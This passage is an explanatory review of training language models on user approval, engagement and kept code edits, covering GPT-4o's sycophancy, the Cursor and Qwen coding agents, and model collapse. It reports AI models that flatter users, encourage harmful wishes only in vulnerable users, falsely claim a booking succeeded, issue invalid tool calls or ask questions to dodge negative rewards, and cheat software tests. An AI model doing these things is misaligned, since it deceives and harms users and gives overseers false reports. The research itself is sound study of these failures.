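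Outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and some of the published figures conflict. *CharacterFlywheel* reports in its text that needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, but its table shows a fall from 48.8% to 20.4%. Different test sets may explain the discrepancy.

The paper reports some outcomes besides engagement. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a mathematics test, version 7 scored 50.5%, while the Llama model Meta built it from scored 68.0%. On a programming test, the scores were 66.6% and 86.0%. These losses would matter in a general assistant, though they may matter little to someone chatting with a fictional character.

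Meta says the characters serve entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but it reports no measure of wellbeing, loneliness, dependence on the characters or time spent with other people, or of whether users were glad of the extra time. Slingshot measured retention in a live test of its combined reward, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned on day seven rose by 2.60 points. Slingshot did not measure depression symptoms, because surveys burden users and those who stop answering may differ from those who continue.

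Zhu and colleagues defend retention by arguing that a chatbot cannot help people who never come back, and they cite research in which heavier users of Ash improved more. This defense is reasonable but incomplete, because people who are already improving may be more willing to continue, and someone who has recovered may have no reason to return.

Rewarding continued use can also reinforce behaviour that a developer would not choose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that heavy chatbot users' conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These correlations may not be causal, because people who want a long conversation may also invite such messages. In an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors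 reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots designed to seek a relationship raised people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 percentage points, compared with chatbots designed to avoid one. A chatbot's design can therefore increase the demand that engagement metrics measure.

Companies that already run A/B tests could measure wellbeing by surveying a random sample of users in each group. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 responses per group, under the usual statistical assumptions. The survey would also have to include people who had stopped using the product, because a version that drove unhappy users away would otherwise appear to improve wellbeing.

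## Flattery and manipulation learned from user approval

Nie and colleagues compared their ending bias to flattery in ChatGPT, referring to an update to GPT-4o, which ran the service at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It published two accounts of what had gone wrong, the second on 2 May.

### The GPT-4o update

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its updates with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about a person.

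Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not claim that the ratings alone were responsible, and neither account includes an experiment that removed them and kept the other changes.

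Small changes can add up. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 0.6 points ahead, and any two leave it 0.2 ahead. All three together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead, and training then makes flattery more common. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

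OpenAI also failed to catch the problem when it tested the finished model. The model generally did well in offline tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

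The A/B test was not an independent check, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with choices between two answers and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

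OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. OpenAI announced these plans in the days after the rollback, so they are not evidence that it carried them out or that they worked.

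### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model might go to win approval. They used simulated users because repeatedly training on real people's reactions would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

The researchers' main model was Llama 3 8B, which had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as those users might. The researchers then trained Llama with KTO on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

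| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
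| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in a similar way.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes. The model learned to give this encouragement only to the small group, which it recognised from clues in the users' backgrounds. It could do this even when the prompts did not describe those users as gullible.

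A model earns the most approval by treating vulnerable users differently from ordinary users. Imagine that 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while 30% of vulnerable users approve of sound advice and 90% approve of encouragement. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice gets approval 79.0% of the time, encouraging everyone gets it 11.6% of the time, and encouraging only the vulnerable users gets it 80.2% of the time. The overall gain is only 1.2 percentage points, but approval from vulnerable users triples, and the model learns how to treat them from their conversations.

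This kind of harm is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix examples from safety datasets into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

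They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. An honest report that the booking had failed still got a bad rating, so training still favored replies that avoided giving one.

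The experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit a weakness in users' feedback, even a rare one. They do not measure how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice. The researchers also call the smoking-advice setting unrealistic. Real users may give a model fewer clues about how they will react. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta also combine user ratings with other rewards, which may limit how much a model learns to exploit users' feedback.

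### How people rate flattering advice

Experiments with people can test whether users approve of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

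People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In a 2025 preprint under the same title, Cheng and colleagues report that these people also rated the answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Friendly wording does not explain the effect on judgment, since a warmer style made no significant difference to how right people felt in a related experiment with invented conflicts. In another experiment, believing that a human rather than an AI had written the reply also made no significant difference.

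The live comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because some people may have disliked the other version's condemnation more than they enjoyed the approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore included a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their experiments, 500 people had short, unlabelled chats with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging version. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

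In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who chatted once with the flattering version did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who chatted with the neutral one. The condemning model may therefore have caused part of the difference that Cheng's group measured, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

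Flattery may also stop earning extra approval beyond a certain point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. The table shows how many points higher, on five-point scales, people rated each version than the version told to put accuracy first. The accuracy figures come from a separate test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

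| Instructions | Correct answers under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| None added | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Putting accuracy first lowered the ratings, but nobody in the study knowingly chose a less accurate assistant. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, because the instructions did not separate tone from agreement. Neither kind of flattery earned significantly higher ratings than the model's normal behaviour. There may have been little room for ratings to rise, because without added instructions the model already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on tests where an unbiased model would score about 50%.

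The effects on what people thought and wrote were small. Naveed and Fain found that people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the normal one. A second group of 198 people used the model for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. Flattery may do more harm in conversations about personal conflicts than in short discussions of policy or help with an email.

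People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than others by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners working on technical problems mostly failed to notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic than the other, although they felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic one. A thumbs-up records neither the flattery nor the improvement, so a developer who wants to know about either has to ask users a more specific question.

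### Models that compete for an audience

Approval can also come from people who never asked for the text, such as customers, voters and readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities who commented on both and picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice and, in the method shown below, also trained it to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or misleading claims.

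| Task and model | Wins against original model | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of faulty texts rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

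El and Zou call this a bargain in which a model gains success by behaving worse, but how much worse varies a great deal. The largest increase in bad behaviour, 189% for Qwen on social media, started from a very low rate, and Llama's posts became more accurate. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

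Real people chose between sales texts from the original and the trained Llama 925 times and picked the trained model's text 56.2% of the time, so the gains with simulated customers carried over to real readers. False claims cannot explain most of this advantage, because misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. The model had mainly become better at selling, and the extra falsehoods were a side effect that measuring sales would not have revealed.

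### Service and influence

People usually rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such a rating depends on what a person expects, and that the model's own words can change those expectations. Their argument can be written in simplified form as

immediate rating = true value + (expected value − true value)

A model can raise its rating by giving better advice or by making the user expect more from the advice than it will deliver. If a shopper expects a television to be worth 5 points, the model earns a rating of 5 whether the television turns out to be worth 5 or 2, so training favours whichever method is easier. When no good outcome is available, the model can raise its rating only by inflating the user's expectations. In the booking experiment, for example, the model could not repair the broken tool, but it could say that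 the booking had gone through.

Approval is still useful evidence, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The gap between expected and true value is small when users can check an answer immediately, for example by running code, but it can be large when the facts are hidden or the consequences come later. Paid raters have the same weakness, as the sycophancy in their judgments shows, but they usually judge other people's conversations, whereas a model that talks directly to its rater can adapt to that person's hopes and fears.

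### Ratings given after the outcome

If early ratings are the problem, developers could ask for ratings later. Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which of three products had it. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

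A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version of the experiment, it judged the conversations right after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first learned whether the product met the customer's need. The researchers call the second version hindsight simulation because a model supplies the outcome instead of a real purchase.

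With immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and utility both rose. Tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses gave similar results.

The team then tried both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding and again after learning the outcome.

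| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test that relied on them would not have favored either assistant, even though one led people to regret their decisions nearly three times as often. The researchers gave participants their requirements, and participants did not spend their own money, so real shoppers might have checked the claims more carefully.

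Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort simulated outcomes. They generate the outcomes independently of what the assistant says, so it cannot earn a better rating by making the simulation too optimistic. It could still learn to give bad advice if the simulation is inaccurate.

The method works well for shopping because anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution. Personal advice often can't be checked this way, and it may change how people judge the result. In the live experiment by Cheng's group, people became more convinced that they were right. If one of them refuses to apologise and loses a friend, they may decide the friend was unreasonable and still think the advice was good, so a delayed rating would again reward bad advice.

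Asking for ratings over a longer period does not necessarily help either. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim's group randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The AI groups discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction might therefore have rewarded the flattering version too. But people gave these ratings at the end of each session and did not review how earlier advice had worked out, so the experiment did not test whether they would still approve of the advice in hindsight.

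Training a model over longer conversations also gives it more time to influence the person who will judge it. Williams's group tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two steps. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over long periods more effective, but they have not shown this.

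Delayed feedback therefore helps most when the user can later find out that the model was wrong, as when a traveller finds that a booking does not exist. If the user has only their own opinion to go on, the delay helps least, because the model may already have changed that opinion.

### Why return visits are not enough

Developers can measure retention without asking users for their opinion. It can also reveal some bad advice, because a traveller who arrives at a hotel without a reservation may stop using the assistant. But people also return to a product because they depend on it. Suppose one chatbot helps 40 of 100 users enough for them to come back. Another might help only 30 but leave 15 others feeling that they have nobody else to ask, so it would retain 45 and do better in an A/B test of retention.

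The three-week experiment gives some evidence that flattery can increase dependence. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering AI than among those who used the neutral one. The flattering AI's users spent about as much time with other people, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Their lower satisfaction was linked to feeling almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

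These effects are small, and the researchers measured how inclined people were to seek advice from the AI, not whether they came back to it. Cheng's group also asked about intentions. Neither study shows that flattery raises retention in a real product, but both suggest that it could do so without improving the advice.

A different behavioural signal may produce a different fault, as when Meta rewarded its assistant for hearts and it learned to say "bye". To distinguish helping users from making them dependent, a developer needs at least one measure that dependence does not improve, such as the accuracy of the advice or users' satisfaction with their relationships outside the product.

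## Coding tools that learn from accepted and kept edits

Programmers leave a clearer record of their reactions than most chatbot users do. When a coding tool suggests a change, the programmer accepts or ignores it, and the tool can later check whether accepted code is still in the file. Unlike a return visit, both signals relate to one particular output, and programmers have a practical reason to remove code that doesn't work. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has trained at least two of its models on this kind of implicit feedback.

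### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that unwanted suggestions interrupt people's work. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, reportedly added a small model to hide suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to avoid making unwanted suggestions.

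In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing nothing is better when the chance is below 25%. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower that threshold to 10%, so the tool's developer decides how many unwanted interruptions to accept for each useful suggestion by choosing these numbers. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, because otherwise closing a bracket would earn as much as writing a correct function.

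The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had previously accepted 100 of 300 suggestions, they would now accept 101 of 237, and rejections would fall from 200 to 136. Jackson's team did not report whether the accepted suggestions were as long or as useful as before.

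Tab's training method, called a policy gradient, needs data from the current model. It estimates how to change the model from

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(action | code)]

where π is the probability that the model takes an action, such as showing a certain suggestion or nothing, given the programmer's code. The average has to cover actions in the proportions that the current model would choose them. If an update cuts the probability of one suggestion from 80% to 20%, the old logs contain it four times too often. They may also contain hardly any of the suggestions that the new model prefers. Cursor therefore releases each update and collects new reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Meta also got better results from recent conversations when it trained its AI characters.

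Whether a developer accepts a suggestion depends on more than its quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found in industrial data that personal habits and project preferences also distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. The way suggestions are presented also affects which ones developers adopt. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites an experiment in which programmers adopted better code when encouraged to look beyond the first suggestion.

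### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated software projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they also train Composer on real use.

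In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the version of Composer in use, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests whether the new version has become significantly worse at anything important and, if not, replaces the old version with it. The process takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the current model. Even so, the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of data.

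Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have reduced complaints. At Chai, a one-second delay shortened chats.

These are Cursor's claims about its own product. It published no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and it did not explain how long an edit had to survive to count. If 80% of edits had survived before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise the share to 81.8%. The two behavioural measures also resemble the reactions that Composer learned from, and OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o has the same weakness.

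Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. This can happen even if invalid calls never earn a reward, because training makes failed attempts less likely and other actions therefore become more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

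In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, with no penalty for code it did not write. It began responding with clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Tab's reward of zero for making no suggestion has the same effect by design, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug expects it to try. Meta had the opposite problem with thumbs-up ratings, which undervalued clarifying questions.

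### Approval and fairness in programmers' replies

Programmers who remove an edit often explain what was wrong with it in their next message, which gives information that the removal alone does not. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team trained a coding agent on such messages. The data came from 125,528 task records of senior Alibaba engineers using a coding assistant in their daily work.

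A Qwen model gave each engineer's reply two labels, one for whether the engineer approved or disapproved of the assistant's last response and one for whether that verdict was fair. If the assistant followed an instruction correctly but the engineer rejected the result, the reply was labelled negative and unfair. Developers can remove such examples or give them less weight.

Apart from the opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Engineers usually moved on to the next task when the assistant had done well. Most complaints concerned faulty execution (56.6%) or misunderstood requests (21.1%).

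The judge rated 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations as reasonable, but it was given only the conversation and summaries of the assistant's actions, and it did not run the code. The figure therefore shows only that the evaluations sounded plausible, not that they were correct.

The Qwen team then compared several ways to use the labels. The table gives average scores on three sets of tasks that involve repairing real software.

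| Treatment of responses that engineers rejected | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitate them like the rest | 41.8% |
| Leave them out | 37.2% |
| Imitate them at half weight | 35.1% |
| Imitate them at 80% weight | 44.4% |
| Make them less likely, using a version of KTO | 47.8% |

Leaving out the rejected responses lowered the score, probably because they still contained a lot of competent work. The best method applied KTO separately to each stretch of a conversation. On an internal company test, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%.

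These results support using approval labels, but the comparison did not include a model trained on an AI judge's opinion of the same responses, formed without the engineers' messages. Some of the gain might therefore have been possible without user feedback, as it was in *WildFeedback*. Senior engineers may also give more reliable criticism than beginners.

### Whether users expose reward hacking

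Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward. But they argue that such exploits are harder to get away with because real users "are less forgiving" than a simulation, so each one effectively serves as a bug report.

For this to work automatically, users have to notice the problem and their reactions have to affect the reward. In Cursor's two examples, users' reactions didn't affect the reward. The company was discarding the broken tool calls, so users' frustration with them could not lower it. The reward also didn't penalize the clarifying questions, and Cursor noticed that problem because its staff were monitoring how often Composer edited code. Monitoring the model in real use helped in both cases, but people had to correct the reward.

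Some hacks may also please users or escape their notice, so a company that relies on complaints will find these later than the hacks that annoy people. Users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the students in Wen's programming experiment accepted many faulty programs.

In another experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, an agent in simulated training earned rewards by passing software tests, and sometimes passed them by looking up the published fix. The team built an automated monitor that checked each attempt for such cheating and reduced the reward when it found any. The share of attempts that passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without detected cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures come from the same monitor, so any cheating it missed was counted as honest success.

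### Code that people keep without checking

People may keep code without checking it because the check seems to take more effort than it is worth. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, and there is a 5% chance of a fault that would take two hours to fix later. Skipping the check adds an average of six minutes of later work, so a busy programmer may reasonably accept the code unread, and the tool still records an acceptance. The incentive to skip the check is even stronger if someone else will have to fix the fault.

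Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. They measured how much of the agents' code ended up in commits, the saved changes in a project's history. They also used a program to scan code for security weaknesses.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that was kept | New weaknesses per 1,000 lines |
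|---|---|---|
| Human only | – | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

People kept more of the agents' code in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, but that code introduced about three times as many weaknesses per line as jointly written code. A reward for kept code would have favoured these sessions. Baumann and colleagues caution that people may have kept more because the code suited them better or because they checked it less. The projects may also have differed, and an automated scanner can raise false alarms.

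The programmers interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, and they objected about as often whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code. This suggests that people can be demanding about the faults they see while missing security weaknesses.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects for 13 months. Agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code for every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. The result was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

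### Defects that appear later

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but many faults take longer to appear. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines were about as likely as human lines to be changed or removed overall, but more likely to be changed by bug fixes, a difference that a measure of survival alone would have missed. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. After adjusting for differences between projects and file types, Xia and Miller estimated that agents' code needed corrections at a 49% higher rate, with a wide margin of error (5% to 112%).

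In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found less cause for concern. They tracked about 649,000 lines of code in 215 projects and found that agents' code was not changed sooner than human code. Bug fixes made up a similar share of the changes to each (35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for human code). In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they reran Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and found that whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. The evidence therefore suggests that agents' code has extra defects but does not settle the question.

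The dispute also shows that survival is hard to turn into a reward. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, a project receives 100 contributions. One contains 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 contain ten lines each, which nobody changes. The reformatting affects 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions, and neither figure indicates a defect. In their real data, improvements and new features accounted for slightly more of the changes to agents' code than bug fixes did, so a penalty for every changed line would often punish code that had worked.

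Good code can also become a burden as a project grows. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) estimates that projects using Cursor had code about 9% more complex than similar projects without it, after adjusting for project size. Greater complexity slowed later development. The study examined Cursor use in general, so it does not show that training on accepted or kept edits caused the extra complexity.

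Waiting longer gives better evidence, but the data may be out of date by the time it arrives. Among the lines that changed in Rahman's study, the median time to the first change was about 40 days. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release about 190 newer versions of Composer in that time, and the feedback would apply to a model no longer in use. Developers could still use later bug fixes to test whether an early signal, such as an edit that survives for an hour, predicts sound code.

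## How generated outputs change the next round of training data

Generated outputs can influence later models in three ways. First, they can enter the training data unchanged. Generated code that programmers keep often ends up in public projects, and people post chatbot replies and share generated images, all of which later models can learn from. Second, people can keep some outputs and discard others, which shifts the data towards what they kept. Third, the outputs can change what people like or believe, so the same people give different feedback next time. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and from proofs about simplified models, because outsiders rarely have records of how a real product and its users changed together.

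### Outputs that enter the training data

Model collapse is a loss of quality or diversity in models that train repeatedly on generated data. Rare material is the most likely to be lost. For example, one text in a million might mention a certain fact, and a model might reproduce this rate exactly. If the next model trains only on a million texts from the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, and later models cannot recover it. The chance is almost the same for any large dataset in which the fact appears once, if the generated dataset is the same size.

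Errors about common material can also build up. A model that estimates an average from 100 human samples has some expected squared error, which we can call one unit. A second model trained on only 100 samples from the first inherits this error and adds about one unit of its own, so the tenth model has an error of about ten units. If each model instead trains on all the earlier samples as well as the new ones, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data and adds 1/10², or 0.01 units. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 units however many models follow.

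*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves the same contrast for linear models. When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, the error stays below a fairly small constant. Both results match the pattern in the researchers' experiments.

Much of the alarm about model collapse came from studies that replaced all the data after each generation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this unrealistic because existing internet data isn't deleted after a model is trained. They also found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted any increase as collapse. Others counted only unlimited growth, and cited the same graph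 as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and Kazdan had co-written some of the studies their paper favours, but the confusion over definitions exists whichever studies one prefers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long total collapse would take in a simple model with full replacement. The number of generations before only one output remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of diversity. With a dataset as large as all the text on the public internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Rare facts can vanish much sooner, even in a single generation. Schaeffer's group expects future models to lose some rare data, but cannot say how much or how quickly.

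Accumulation alone stops the error from growing but does not make it shrink. For that, models need new human data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how much they need when each new batch mixes human and generated samples without labels. They assumed that the human data follows a normal distribution and that each model estimates its mean and spread from everything collected so far. The estimates converge to the truth if, and only if, the following sum is infinite:

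sum over all rounds of (human share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t in round t. Any fixed human share above zero is enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The human share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly, such as 1/log t, but 1/√t falls too fast.

Convergence can still be very slow. If generated samples make up less than half of each batch, the error in the mean falls at the same rate as with human data alone, but above half it falls more slowly. When 90% of each batch comes from the model, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much.

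Other recent papers are less optimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that developers need more human data than earlier work implied, and that keeping a small fixed share of it is not enough. According to the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines image generators that turn noise into pictures step by step. These generators drift away from the real data even when every round of training includes fresh human examples, because an approximation in the method adds an error each round.

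These results need not contradict Turgeman and Tirer's. Their estimator can match a normal distribution exactly given enough data, whereas an image generator has systematic errors that more data does not remove. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists the methods for which researchers have proved that mixing human and generated data limits collapse, including linear models, normal distributions and some simple classifiers. Error in such models therefore need not grow without limit if developers keep their human data. Researchers have not yet established how much fresh human data a large language model needs.

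Most of this research concerns the huge text collections that models first learn from. Training on feedback is closer to replacement. Meta and Cursor, for example, both rely on data from recent versions of their models. Habits can grow in such a loop, as emoji use did in Meta's characters. However, results for pure replacement do not apply directly to these companies, because they start from models already trained on a large body of human work and their users supply new requests and reactions in every round.

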